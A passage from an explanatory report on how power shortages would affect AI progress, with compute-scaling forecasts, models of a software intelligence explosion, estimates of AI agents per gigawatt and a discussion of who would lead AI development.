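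They then fitted lines with the same slope to all 30 data points, letting each combination of model family and benchmark start at its own level. Compute explained 90.6 percent of the remaining variation in time horizons (the shared-slope R²). The largest models did somewhat worse than the lines predicted, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which gave its largest model relatively little data for its size. To correct for this, the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have trained an equally good model, which raised the R² to 94.9 percent.

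These results cover about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider them decisive. A slightly curved line fits better still, with an R² of 0.972. On this curve, each further increase in compute lengthens the time horizon by less, so the forecast delays are longer. AI reaches one-week tasks seven years late, compared with two years late in the main forecast.

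The test checks only how training compute affects the time horizon. It cannot show that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, and the forecast delays rely heavily on that assumption.

### The forecasts from OpenAI's spending plans

To produce dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information. They assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep rising at the historical rate, and that growth after 2030 would continue at the pace of the last projected year. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then more slowly.

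AI would complete one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. The delay is longer because AI reaches a given task length later at 80 percent reliability than at 50 percent, so more of the remaining progress falls in the years of slow growth.

The projections OpenAI made in 2025 reflect how much it expected to spend, and the slowdown in them could come from money alone, so these dates don't describe a power shortage. But the rule that links compute to capability applies to any path of compute growth, so it can also be used to estimate the delay in each of the three shortage cases.

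### The delay in each case

METR's data show the time horizon doubling every seven months on average between 2019 and 2025. If this pace goes with the present growth in compute of 2.6 times a year, the doubling time in a shortage is:

*new doubling time = 7 months × ln 2.6 ÷ ln (new yearly growth in compute)*

Slower growth in power raises the doubling time to about 11 months, and a fixed ceiling raises it to about 20. The table shows how long each case would delay a hundredfold increase in the time horizon, for example from one working day to about five months. It also repeats the calculation with a doubling time of four months to illustrate the effect of faster progress.

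| Case | Doubling time if the trend is 7 months | Delay | Doubling time if the trend is 4 months | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present trend | 7 months | none (reached in 3.9 years) | 4 months | none (reached in 2.2 years) |
| Late power | 20 months for two years, then 7 | 1.3 years | 11 months for two years, then 4 | 1.3 years |
| Slower growth | 11 months | 2.3 years | 6 months | 1.3 years |
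| Fixed ceiling | 20 months | 7.1 years | 11 months | 4.1 years |

Under this rule, capability falls behind by exactly as long as compute does. A year without new power would delay capability by about eight months, the same as on the view that developers would find the power. Large delays come from lasting shortages, and they also depend on how far away transformative AI is. If AI needs only another year or two of normal progress to become transformative, even a fixed ceiling would delay it by about two to four years.

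The table probably overstates the delay in the early years of a fixed ceiling. Algorithmic progress would slow gradually to its new rate, because developers would still have far more experimental compute than their past discoveries had required. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, at present growth rates, progress gets halfway to a new rate within months. Their equations imply that this would take almost three times as long under a fixed ceiling.

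On the other hand, the starting point may be too optimistic. A seven-month doubling time means the time horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, and OpenAI's compute grew at nearly that rate over the same period. World compute is now growing by a factor of only 2.6 a year, and the leading developers' compute has been growing faster because they have been taking a larger share. If their compute grew no faster than the world total, the rule would predict a doubling time of almost nine months even without a shortage.

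The most disputable assumption is that compute, not researchers' labor, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues tried adding human researchers to the equation, using OpenAI's staff growth of 1.6 times a year. Halving compute growth then reduced the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. Labor matters more when compute grows very slowly. With the same numbers, the doubling time under a fixed ceiling would be about 15 months instead of 20. This version counts only human staff. If AI systems could do the research themselves, labor could grow much faster than 1.6 times a year. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecasts would stop applying once a software-only intelligence explosion began.

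## The view that software progress would continue without new power

The forecasts of a long delay assume that developers need ever more computing to find better algorithms. Researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to very advanced AI, argue that this could change once AI systems do the research themselves. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes a feedback loop that could run on a fixed stock of chips, without new power plants. AI systems take over AI research and find better algorithms. These let the same chips run more AI systems, or more capable ones, which find the next improvements sooner.

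Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company already delegates a growing share of AI development to its own models and works faster as a result, though no model can yet design and develop its successor alone. If the trend continues, Anthropic expects it to produce such a model, "given enough compute."

Software also contributes a large part of today's progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that improvements made after training, such as better use of tools, multiply the threefold yearly gain from better training algorithms by another factor of 3. If researchers could keep finding improvements at the same pace, software would still provide a ninefold yearly gain without any growth in compute.

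### How many AI researchers the existing chips could run

Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips needed to train a leading model in early 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. The number of copies grows as developers scale up training. With 100 times the training compute, the most efficient model is about ten times larger and takes ten times as much compute to run, so the larger stock of chips can run ten times as many copies. A power ceiling would end this source of growth, but developers could still run as many copies as before.

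The best-known estimate of this workforce comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. Its computing supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), estimates that the leading company will have about 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year and assumes that it will use 6 percent of them to run AI researchers. The supplement's summary gives about a million copies thinking at 50 times human speed. Its detailed table gives 600,000 copies at roughly 40 times human speed, equivalent to 24 million researchers working at human speed.

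A shortage would leave the company with fewer chips, but it might still have plenty of AI labor. At Dean's ratios, 6 percent of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would run about 60,000 copies. Dean assumes special chips with twice the usual memory bandwidth, so ordinary chips might run 30,000. At 40 times human speed, those 30,000 copies would do the work of more than a million people, which is several times Eth and Davidson's estimate of the number of people doing AI software research worldwide.

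These figures measure thinking speed, not useful results. Eth and Davidson warn that the first AI systems able to do all of the research might need thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, and the copies that OpenAI's 2025 chips could run would do the work of only a few hundred. A power ceiling would severely limit research at that stage. They expect the stage to be short, because software efficiency has been doubling about every six months, which cuts the computing power needed to run a given model to a quarter each year.

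Dean keeps the share for AI researchers at 6 percent because a larger workforce would lack the compute to test its ideas. In the scenario, experiments already take 35 percent of the company's compute by late 2027. It is unsettled how much this would slow research. Whitfill and Wu (2025) got opposite answers from two versions of their model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

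### The condition for accelerating progress

More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easiest discoveries come first. To weigh the gain from more researchers against the growing difficulty of discoveries, Eth and Davidson imagine a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double software efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers.

Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. The number of researchers keeps growing, but progress slows because each doubling takes longer than the last.

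If the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half, the first three doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month. If the pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. That can't happen, but it shows how quickly the loop could accelerate before something else stopped it.

Eth and Davidson summarize this contest in one number, *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. "Software" here includes gains in ability as well as efficiency, measured by how much they add to the AI systems' research output. Doubling the software once requires 1/*r* doublings of total research, so each software doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. Meanwhile, the AI workforce has doubled. Dividing by two gives the time:

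*time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last doubling*

When *r* is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. When *r* is less than 1, each takes more.

The equation for algorithmic progress in the previous section, with its exponents λ for research effort and β for the growing difficulty of new ideas, leads to the same condition. If AI systems supply the effort, it equals the efficiency of the software, *A*, multiplied by the compute that runs them, *C*:

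*growth of A ∝ (A × C)^λ ÷ A^β = C^λ × A^(λ−β)*

With *C* fixed, growth speeds up if *r*, which is λ ÷ β, is greater than 1. The value of *r* used there for OpenAI was 0.95, just below that threshold. However, that estimate used experimental compute as the measure of research effort, and the Forethought argument depends on labor being able to substitute for that compute.

The table applies Eth and Davidson's rule to a fixed stock of chips, with their illustrative assumption that the first doubling after full automation takes one month.

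| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until software is 32 times better | Time until software is 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 8 years | over 1,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 10 months | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

Software progress could be fast for a while even if *r* is below 1 and the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. If *r* were 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in ten months. Eth and Davidson consider that roughly comparable to the recent yearly improvement of leading AI systems, including gains from new hardware. A limit on power that took effect after full automation might therefore go unnoticed for most of a year.

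The differences between the rows would probably be smaller in practice. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, which brings every row closer to the result for *r* = 1. New models also take about three months to train, so software could not double every few days by retraining alone. Developers can improve a finished model much faster than they can train a new one, and Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to shorten training runs too.

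### What past research implies about *r*

Eth and Davidson estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. For image recognition, they cite an Epoch AI analysis with a central estimate of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimization), 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

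Most of these numbers are above 1, but they are weak evidence about automated AI research. The image-recognition figure measures how efficiently systems train, while the size of the AI workforce depends on how efficiently they run. The figure also counts people who published papers as the only research input, although they had increasing amounts of compute for experiments. If that compute caused some of the progress, *r* for labor alone is lower than the estimate.

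Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, cite an adjusted estimate of 1.2 for software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range covers almost all the times in the table for the same improvement, from eight years to ten weeks. They estimate about a 50 percent chance that the software loop alone would accelerate, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

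Economists have since studied the question more generally. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that AI can drive without any growth in human labor, training compute or other outside inputs. Such an acceleration could continue under a power ceiling. According to the paper, fully automating AI research is not enough by itself, because better algorithms must also improve the specific abilities that AI systems need to find more of them. In a note for METR (2026), two of these economists wrote that shortages of data, compute or experiments could end an acceleration early, but they did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

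### How far software could improve

Eth and Davidson accept the common objection that software must run into physical limits. Signals inside a chip travel at a finite speed, and a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs. As software approached the limit, *r* would fall below 1 and the loop would slow down. But they argue that the limit may be so distant that AI would become far more capable than people before then.

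Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much more efficiently AI could learn. It estimates that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime, and assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will take 10²⁹ operations to train. Such an AI would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, so matching the brain would be an improvement of five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). AI could also become more efficient than the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and brains had to evolve to fit in a skull and run on food. Forethought allows another four to ten orders of magnitude for these reasons, for a midpoint of about 12 in total.

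The first part of this calculation depends on how inefficient human-level AI will be. If a model trained with around 10²⁶ operations, as recent leading models were, matched top experts, the gap to the brain would be two orders of magnitude instead of five, and the midpoint would drop from 12 to 9. The second part rests mostly on opinion. In a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the Forethought paper behind these numbers, its author said the estimates for this part came from interviews about possible gains beyond the brain and called them "especially speculative."

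Even nine orders of magnitude would allow about 30 doublings, and the last column of the table involves only ten. Physical limits are therefore a weak reason to expect the loop to stop early, but diminishing returns or a lack of experiments could stop it much sooner.

### A model with a physical limit

Better software still has to run on something. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a paper from September 2026, models the feedback loop and then adds a limit on hardware and power. Capability, *x*, grows according to:

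*rate of change of x = b × f(x) × e^Φ*

Here *b* is the basic pace of research, and *f(x)* shrinks as discoveries get harder. Φ is the boost from AI assistance. It depends on the AI's capability half a year earlier, because an improvement takes time to reach the next model. Whether the loop amplifies itself depends on a reproduction number, similar to the one for an epidemic:

*R = χ × a ÷ σ*

*a* measures how much a gain in the AI's research ability raises research productivity. Only a fraction of that gain, χ, carries through testing and training to the next model. σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones when *R* is greater than 1, but its effect fades when *R* is less than 1. The formula doesn't include the basic pace of research, so extra compute can speed up progress without making the loop self-amplifying.

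Burtsev measures capability, *x*, on a scale from 0 today to 1 at the limit of present methods, with human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. As *x* rises toward 1, χ rises from one half toward 1, and σ, which equals 2 ÷ (1 − *x*), grows without limit. With *a* = 3, *R* starts at 0.75, rises slightly above 1 and returns to about 0.75 by the time AI reaches human level. Superintelligence follows 12 years later. With *a* = 15, *R* is still about 3.7 at human level, and superintelligence follows in less than six months. Without any feedback, going from human level to superintelligence takes 72 years. Burtsev chose these values to show different patterns, not to forecast dates.

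The physical limit works through the compute that each level of capability needs. AI companies can use a capability only if the available compute is sufficient:

*C_required(x) ≤ C_available(t)*

The requirement grows exponentially with capability:

*C_required(x) = C_required(human level) × e^(κ(x − 0.5))*

Two ratios then determine when the limit binds. Headroom, *F*, is the compute available when human-level AI would arrive without a limit, divided by the compute human-level AI needs. *Q* is the compute superintelligence needs, divided by the compute human-level AI needs. Burtsev sets *Q* at 100 and lets available compute grow at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year, or about 28 percent annually. This is slower than the roughly 40 percent a year that better chips add under the fixed power ceiling used earlier.

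Enough compute for superintelligence becomes available *ln(Q ÷ F) ÷ 0.25* years after human-level AI would have arrived. The table shows the delays found by comparing this time with the two software paths. Burtsev applies the limit only to the weaker loop, with *a* = 3. The last column extends the calculation to the stronger loop.

| Headroom | Delay to human-level AI | Delay to superintelligence with *a* = 3 | Delay to superintelligence with *a* = 15 |
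|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | 9.7 years |
| 2 | none | 3.8 years | 15 years |
| 0.75 | 1.2 years | 7.7 years | 19 years |

If the power limit binds before human-level AI, it delays both human-level AI and the next milestone. If it binds afterwards, it delays only the next milestone. If there is ample spare power and the feedback loop is weak, the limit never binds.

The last column shows a longer delay for a stronger loop, because its software would be ready in months while the compute would still take years to build. This seems to count against the view that software can do without new power, but the result depends almost entirely on *Q*. If available compute stopped growing altogether, companies could run superintelligence only if *F* were at least as large as *Q*. Burtsev set *Q* to 100 as an illustration. Eth and Davidson in effect argue that *Q* could be close to 1, since better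 algorithms reduce the compute that any given ability needs. Nobody has measured *Q*, and it matters more to the outcome than the exact size of the power shortage.

Burtsev's model may also underestimate the delay from an early limit. In the model, software keeps improving at full speed even when companies lack the compute to run the resulting AI. In practice, AI can't do research without compute to run on. Burtsev acknowledges that compute can strengthen the loop itself, but leaves this effect out of the calculation. Including it would lengthen the 1.2-year delay to human-level AI.

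### How a power ceiling would change takeoff

A ceiling reached before AI can do most AI research would delay the start of takeoff. People would still be doing much of the research, with little growth in compute for their experiments, so the multi-year delays calculated in the previous section could apply. Takeoff would also begin with fewer chips, and so with fewer AIs doing research. A ceiling reached after automation would not prevent the software loop from starting, and might hardly slow it if *Q* is small.

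Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops that could speed up AI progress, in which AI improves software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chip factories. They expect AI to automate software research first, because it is entirely virtual, and chip production last, because it requires physical work throughout the supply chain. A fixed limit on power would affect the three loops very differently.

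| Feedback loop | Main source of delay | Effect of a fixed power ceiling | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a model | little, if experiments are not the limit | about 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | months to adapt factories, about a year to make as many chips as already exist | continues as operators replace old chips | about 6 orders of magnitude |
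| Chip production | years to build factories | stops, because additional chips have no power | about 5 orders of magnitude on Earth |

Forethought's estimates for hardware depend directly on energy. Chips of the present type could do about 200 times as many operations per joule, and other designs might gain roughly another four orders of magnitude. At the present rate of 1.4 times a year, the factor of 200 would take 16 years, though AI chip designers might work faster. Forethought also estimates that chip production could grow by five orders of magnitude, but a power ceiling would rule this out because the estimate assumes that AI gets a hundred times its present share of electricity and that about 3,000 times as much energy is captured, mostly from sunlight.

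Davidson and colleagues put the chance of accelerating progress at about 50 percent for software alone, 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and 90 percent with chip production included. By these numbers, a permanent ceiling on power would reduce the chance of an eventual acceleration from 90 to 75 percent, but would not change the 50 percent chance that software alone is enough.

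They also outline three possible courses for takeoff. In a gradual scenario, software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate progress, so takeoff has to wait for AI to expand the whole industry, and a lasting power ceiling could prevent it entirely. In a bumpy scenario, software rapidly improves by about three orders of magnitude and then slows, and later progress depends on chips and factories. A power ceiling would lengthen the pause between these two phases, perhaps by years, after AI had already become very capable. In a rapid scenario, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips. A power ceiling would matter little until the software phase ended.

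By then, AI might be able to end the shortage itself. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls it "quite plausible" that AI would improve very quickly after automating AI research, but says hardly anyone has studied how fast it could then build physical technology. The one public example Epoch AI found is by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labor and calculated that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. That economy would first need many capable robots, and building them would take factories, materials and electricity.

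## The view that power would limit AI's work in the economy more than its abilities

A limit on electricity that barely slowed AI research could still keep AI out of most workplaces. A company trains a model once, but each extra copy it runs needs more chips and electricity. Tens of thousands of copies might be enough to automate research inside one company, but doing a large share of the world's office work would take hundreds of millions. On this view, a shortage would leave the world with very capable AI that is scarce and expensive.

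Training fits within a power limit fairly easily. A one-gigawatt site running at a third of its rated speed could train a model with ten times the compute of a recent leading model in about a month. But the compute needed to serve customers grows with every new use. Lennart Heim, a co-founder of Epoch AI who led compute research at a RAND center, says in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, providers need close to 100 times the compute.

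### Tokens and the cost of long contexts

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The input tokens of a request include the question, any attached documents and the earlier steps of the conversation, and the model writes output tokens in response. Its context is all the text it can use at a given moment. A chatbot's context may be a few thousand tokens long, but the context of an agent that writes software includes files and records of its own work, and can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens.

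Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many output tokens the world could produce with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025. It assumes that all 3.4 million of them run Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, 6 billion with 25,000 input tokens, and 0.5 billion with 128,000. Making the input 16 times longer, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, cuts the output by a factor of 40.

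The reason is how the chips handle a request. They first process the whole input, comparing each token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the input doubles the number of tokens and the comparisons for each token, so the total number of comparisons quadruples. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips must read the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory, along with a stored record of the user's context called the KV cache. They read the parameters once for all the users they serve together, but they must read a separate cache for each user. Each cache takes up about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens and about 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000.

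Epoch AI works through the case of one GB200 rack, which holds 72 chips, serving *B* users at once with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens each:

*calculation time ≈ 1.5 × B milliseconds*

*memory time ≈ 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds*

The rack can calculate and read memory simultaneously, so the slower of the two determines its speed. With few users, reading memory takes longer, at a fixed 869 milliseconds, and another user adds almost no time. Beyond about 870 users, calculation takes longer and each additional user slows down the others. With 25,000 input tokens, the rack reaches that point at 130 users. After comparing its model with tests on real hardware, Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 rack outputs 400,000 tokens a second for the shorter requests.

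The estimate for the longest contexts is probably too low for agents, because Epoch AI treats every request as new. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents mostly reread what they have already seen, and chips can keep the cache from the previous step. In the coding sessions behind the benchmark in *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), chips could reuse more than 95 percent of the cache. Reuse avoids most of the work of processing the input, but the chips still have to read the cache for each token they generate.

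### AI workers per gigawatt

Nvidia rates a GB200 rack at about 120 kilowatts. Adding 14 percent for cooling and other overheads, as Epoch AI did in its cost estimate, gives 137 kilowatts. The test fleet of Quilici and colleagues runs more than 1,000 chips of various kinds on about 2 megawatts, or roughly 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a rack of 72 chips would draw 144 kilowatts, and all the chips in Epoch AI's estimate would draw about 7 gigawatts.

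How many tokens a worker needs is harder to say. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day. If an AI worker needs the same amount:

*workers per gigawatt = output tokens per second per gigawatt × 86,400 ÷ 1,000,000*

The table compares the results with the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States and the world's 3.6 billion workers of all kinds.

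| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | AI workers per gigawatt | Power to match US knowledge workers | Power to match the world's workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 250 million | 0.4 GW | 15 GW |
| 25,000 | 74 million | 1.4 GW | 49 GW |
| 128,000 | 6 million | 16 GW | 580 GW |

All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 need 30 GW of power. Half of that could run an AI worker for every human worker if contexts are short, but the same workforce would need almost 20 times the full 30 GW with the longest contexts.

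The million-token figure is for an employee working with AI's help, and an AI doing the whole job might need far more. Some of Apple's engineers can reportedly spend $300 a day on AI, enough to buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. At that rate, a gigawatt would support only 250,000 workers with the longest contexts. The million-token figure could also be too high. Epoch AI's conversion assumes 25 input tokens for each output token. If Meta's employees used 128, the same monthly total would contain only about 180,000 output tokens per person per day, and a gigawatt would support 34 million such workers.

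*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates from the supply of chips that the hardware made from 2025 through 2027 could run enough copies of the best models, working day and night, to match the hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With cheaper models, the same hardware could match the hours of 8 billion. If power for AI kept growing at its present rate, it would reach roughly 100 GW by the end of 2027. The estimates would then equal 1.4 to 7 million full-time workers per gigawatt for the best models, close to the long-context row of the table, and about 80 million for the cheaper ones.

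If power instead stayed at 30 GW and operators used it all to run these newer chips, the best models could supply the hours of 42 to 210 million workers, but only if companies used all their compute for this work and none for research. Li and Bye conservatively assume that 20 percent of compute serves paying customers. That would supply the hours of 8 to 42 million workers, or at most about 1 percent of the world's workforce. If their work were of average value, it would add well under 1 percent to world output, since labor earns only a little over half of world income. AI could therefore be better than people at most office work and still have a small effect on the economy. However, this conclusion depends on using the best models, and the estimate counts hours rather than work done, although AI often works faster than people.

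### More agents from the same power

Chips are improving at running agents much faster than their calculation speed suggests. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares that growth with a rise of only 2.6 times in compute. The index behind the comparison also counts memory and communication between chips, as Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, explains. Long-context work often has to wait for memory, so better memory lets the same compute run more agents. Each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as many as a year earlier. The growth identity used for compute then gains a third factor:

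*growth in agents = growth in power × growth in compute per watt × growth in agents per unit of compute*

At present rates, this is about 1.9 × 1.4 × 1.8. Without any new power, the last two factors would still multiply the number of agents by about 2.5 each year.

| Case | Compute after four years | Capacity for agents after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Present trend | 46× | 450× |
| Late power | 13× | 130× |
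| Slower growth | 11× | 110× |
| Fixed ceiling | 3.8× | 38× |

After four years, a fixed ceiling on power would leave the economy with a twelfth of the AI labor it would otherwise have had, but that labor would still grow. Two more years of these efficiency gains would raise the 8 to 42 million workers calculated above to between 50 and 260 million. The argument for a lasting economic limit therefore depends on efficiency gains slowing down.

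Gains in work per megawatt may not slow soon. *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports a benchmark in which a megawatt of GB300 chips ran 61,400 agents at once, compared with 2,600 for the older H200. The figures imply less than 1 kilowatt per chip, so they probably leave out cooling, but the ratio is still about 24. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's own measurements of its next system, Vera Rubin, which handled up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as GB300. These comparisons are between particular chips, and the 30-fold gain is Nvidia's best result. The world's capacity grew only 4.6 times, even with new power, because most chips in service are not the newest. Replacing them also takes high-bandwidth memory, which Li and Bye consider the bottleneck in AI chip production.

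Agents also use more tokens for each job, which can cancel much of the gain from better chips. Koparkar cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, showing that agent workloads use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that AI prices, adjusted for the quality of the models, were falling by about half each year, though that figure changes by two thirds if benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data are left out. The paper also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Newer models reason at greater length, and their token use rose faster than token prices fell. This suggests that capacity for agents can grow much faster than the amount of work they finish, although some of the extra tokens may improve the work.

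### Who would get scarce AI labor

Epoch AI expects the supply of tokens from a model of fixed size to grow about 3.4 times a year, while its rough indicators of demand are growing about tenfold. It puts demand at current prices somewhere between 0.2 and 4 billion output tokens a second, based on software engineers using AI as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. If both trends continued, demand would catch up with supply after:

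*years = ln (supply ÷ demand) ÷ ln (10 ÷ 3.4)*

A shortage would arrive in just over four years with the lowest demand and short contexts, or in about ten months with the lowest demand and the longest contexts. With the highest demand and the longest contexts, there is already a shortage. Epoch AI judges Kimi K2.6 to be smaller than the leading models, so a shortage would come sooner for them.

Companies have so far rationed AI mostly by limiting use. In March 2026, some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude used up their five-hour allowances in 20 minutes, and the company told subscribers that their allowances would run down faster at peak hours. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as demand for its coding agent surged. Heim told Scientific American that companies prefer limits because everyone still gets some access, but he expects them to raise prices eventually. He also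 points to shortages of chips and memory, so these episodes do not show that power was the cause.

Prices could rise a long way before customers stopped buying. A one-gigawatt site, at the rent of $10 to 12 billion a year given earlier, could support 6 million AI workers with the longest contexts, at a cost of about $1,800 a year each. If each did work worth $50,000 a year, the price could rise almost thirtyfold before it exceeded the value of the work. Companies would first drop the uses that earn less per token, such as agents left running on projects unlikely to succeed.

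Ordinary chatbot users might fare better than expected. Someone who pays $20 a month and receives 10,000 output tokens a day pays about $66 per million tokens, compared with about $5 for the AI worker. Subscribers who run agents all day for a flat fee cost companies the most. Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper models, which are improving fast enough to match today's best models soon. The largest models would go to customers such as software companies, to whom the newest abilities are worth a high price. A shortage could therefore widen the gap between the best AI and the AI most people use.

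High prices would also make it harder for developers to choose between running experiments and serving customers. A power shortage can leave AI's abilities unaffected only if developers are willing to give up a growing amount of revenue.

Once the most valuable uses took up all the available compute, AI could spread further only through better efficiency or more power. If efficiency stopped improving and power grew 30% a year, the amount of AI labor would take more than two and a half years to double.

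### What an economic model of AI and electricity finds

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, study the long-run demand for power after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. They add an AI industry to GCAM, a model that links energy markets, the economy and the climate. Electricity use is the amount of computing multiplied by the energy each operation needs:

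*E(t) = S(t) × γ(t)*

The amount of computing, *S*, depends on income and prices. If the energy per operation, *γ*, never fell, American AI data centers would use about 420 terawatt-hours in 2030 (an average of 48 GW) and 830 in 2050 (95 GW), or roughly a tenth of the country's electricity.

Changing the assumption about how strongly customers respond to prices changed electricity use by no more than 5 percent. The assumption about income mattered far more. In the main case, demand for AI rises 2.5 percent for each 1 percent rise in income, and raising that to 3.5 percent increased mid-century electricity use by about 150 percent. Efficiency gains could outweigh all of this growth. When computing per unit of energy doubled every 2.34 years until 2035, electricity demand fell so low that Kim and colleagues call the result implausible and use it only as an extreme case. The energy efficiency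 of AI chips is currently improving slightly faster than that.

The weak response to prices suggests that AI companies would outbid other users of electricity before cutting their own use much. But Kim and colleagues based their assumptions about these responses on studies of internet services, not on observations of a shortage. Their model also sets no limit on the power supply, so it estimates how much electricity AI would demand but not what the economy would lose if that demand went unmet.

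The model also projects only modest change after AGI. In its main case, AI computing grows by about 3.5 percent a year between 2030 and 2050, compared with about 160 percent now. If AI workers raised incomes substantially, people would demand more AI, and by the model's logic electricity use would rise much further. An electricity shortage would interrupt this feedback loop by holding down both the supply of AI labor and the income that pays for more of it.

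### Organizations and regulation as the slower limit

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how quickly people and organizations change will determine the pace of its effects. Before a hospital can hand diagnoses over to AI, it has to decide who is responsible for the AI's mistakes, rearrange its staff's work and satisfy regulators. Extra electricity would not speed up any of this. Kapoor and his colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, which would mean people keep doing much office work for longer.

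If they are right, the world could have more AI labor than it can use. Li and Bye estimate that selling a fifth of the compute available by the end of 2027 would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices, but AI developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion even if it kept growing fivefold annually. Li and Bye leave open whether demand will catch up or companies will be left with a glut of agents.

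Prices help show whether scarce compute or slow adoption is limiting AI more. Rents rise when customers compete for scarce chips or power, and fall when organizations adopt AI slowly and chips sit idle. Rents for AI chips rose in 2026 and providers limited use, so compute was the tighter constraint that year. But much of the demand came from software companies, which can test an AI's work quickly and need few outside approvals. Quilici and colleagues report that long-context agent work now dominates the traffic on companies' chips, and software is its leading use. Power could therefore hold back AI in programming while organizational obstacles hold it back in medicine or law.

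Slow adoption would also make a later power limit less severe, because chips would keep improving in the meantime. If an industry took five years to reorganize around AI, and the number of agents per gigawatt kept growing 2.5-fold each year, the same power could run almost 100 times as many agents by the end of that period.

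## Who would lead AI development if power were scarce

A power shortage would hurt some AI developers more than others. Some people expect it to leave frontier AI to the few companies that can secure gigawatts of power. Others expect frontier AI to move to places with spare electricity, especially China and the Gulf states.

### The barrier to a gigawatt

A gigawatt site is expensive to build. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that xAI's newer Memphis site had cost $35.8 billion by the summer, when it had 946 megawatts of computing equipment. A company also needs a place in the grid queue or a reservation for turbines, and either can mean a wait of years.

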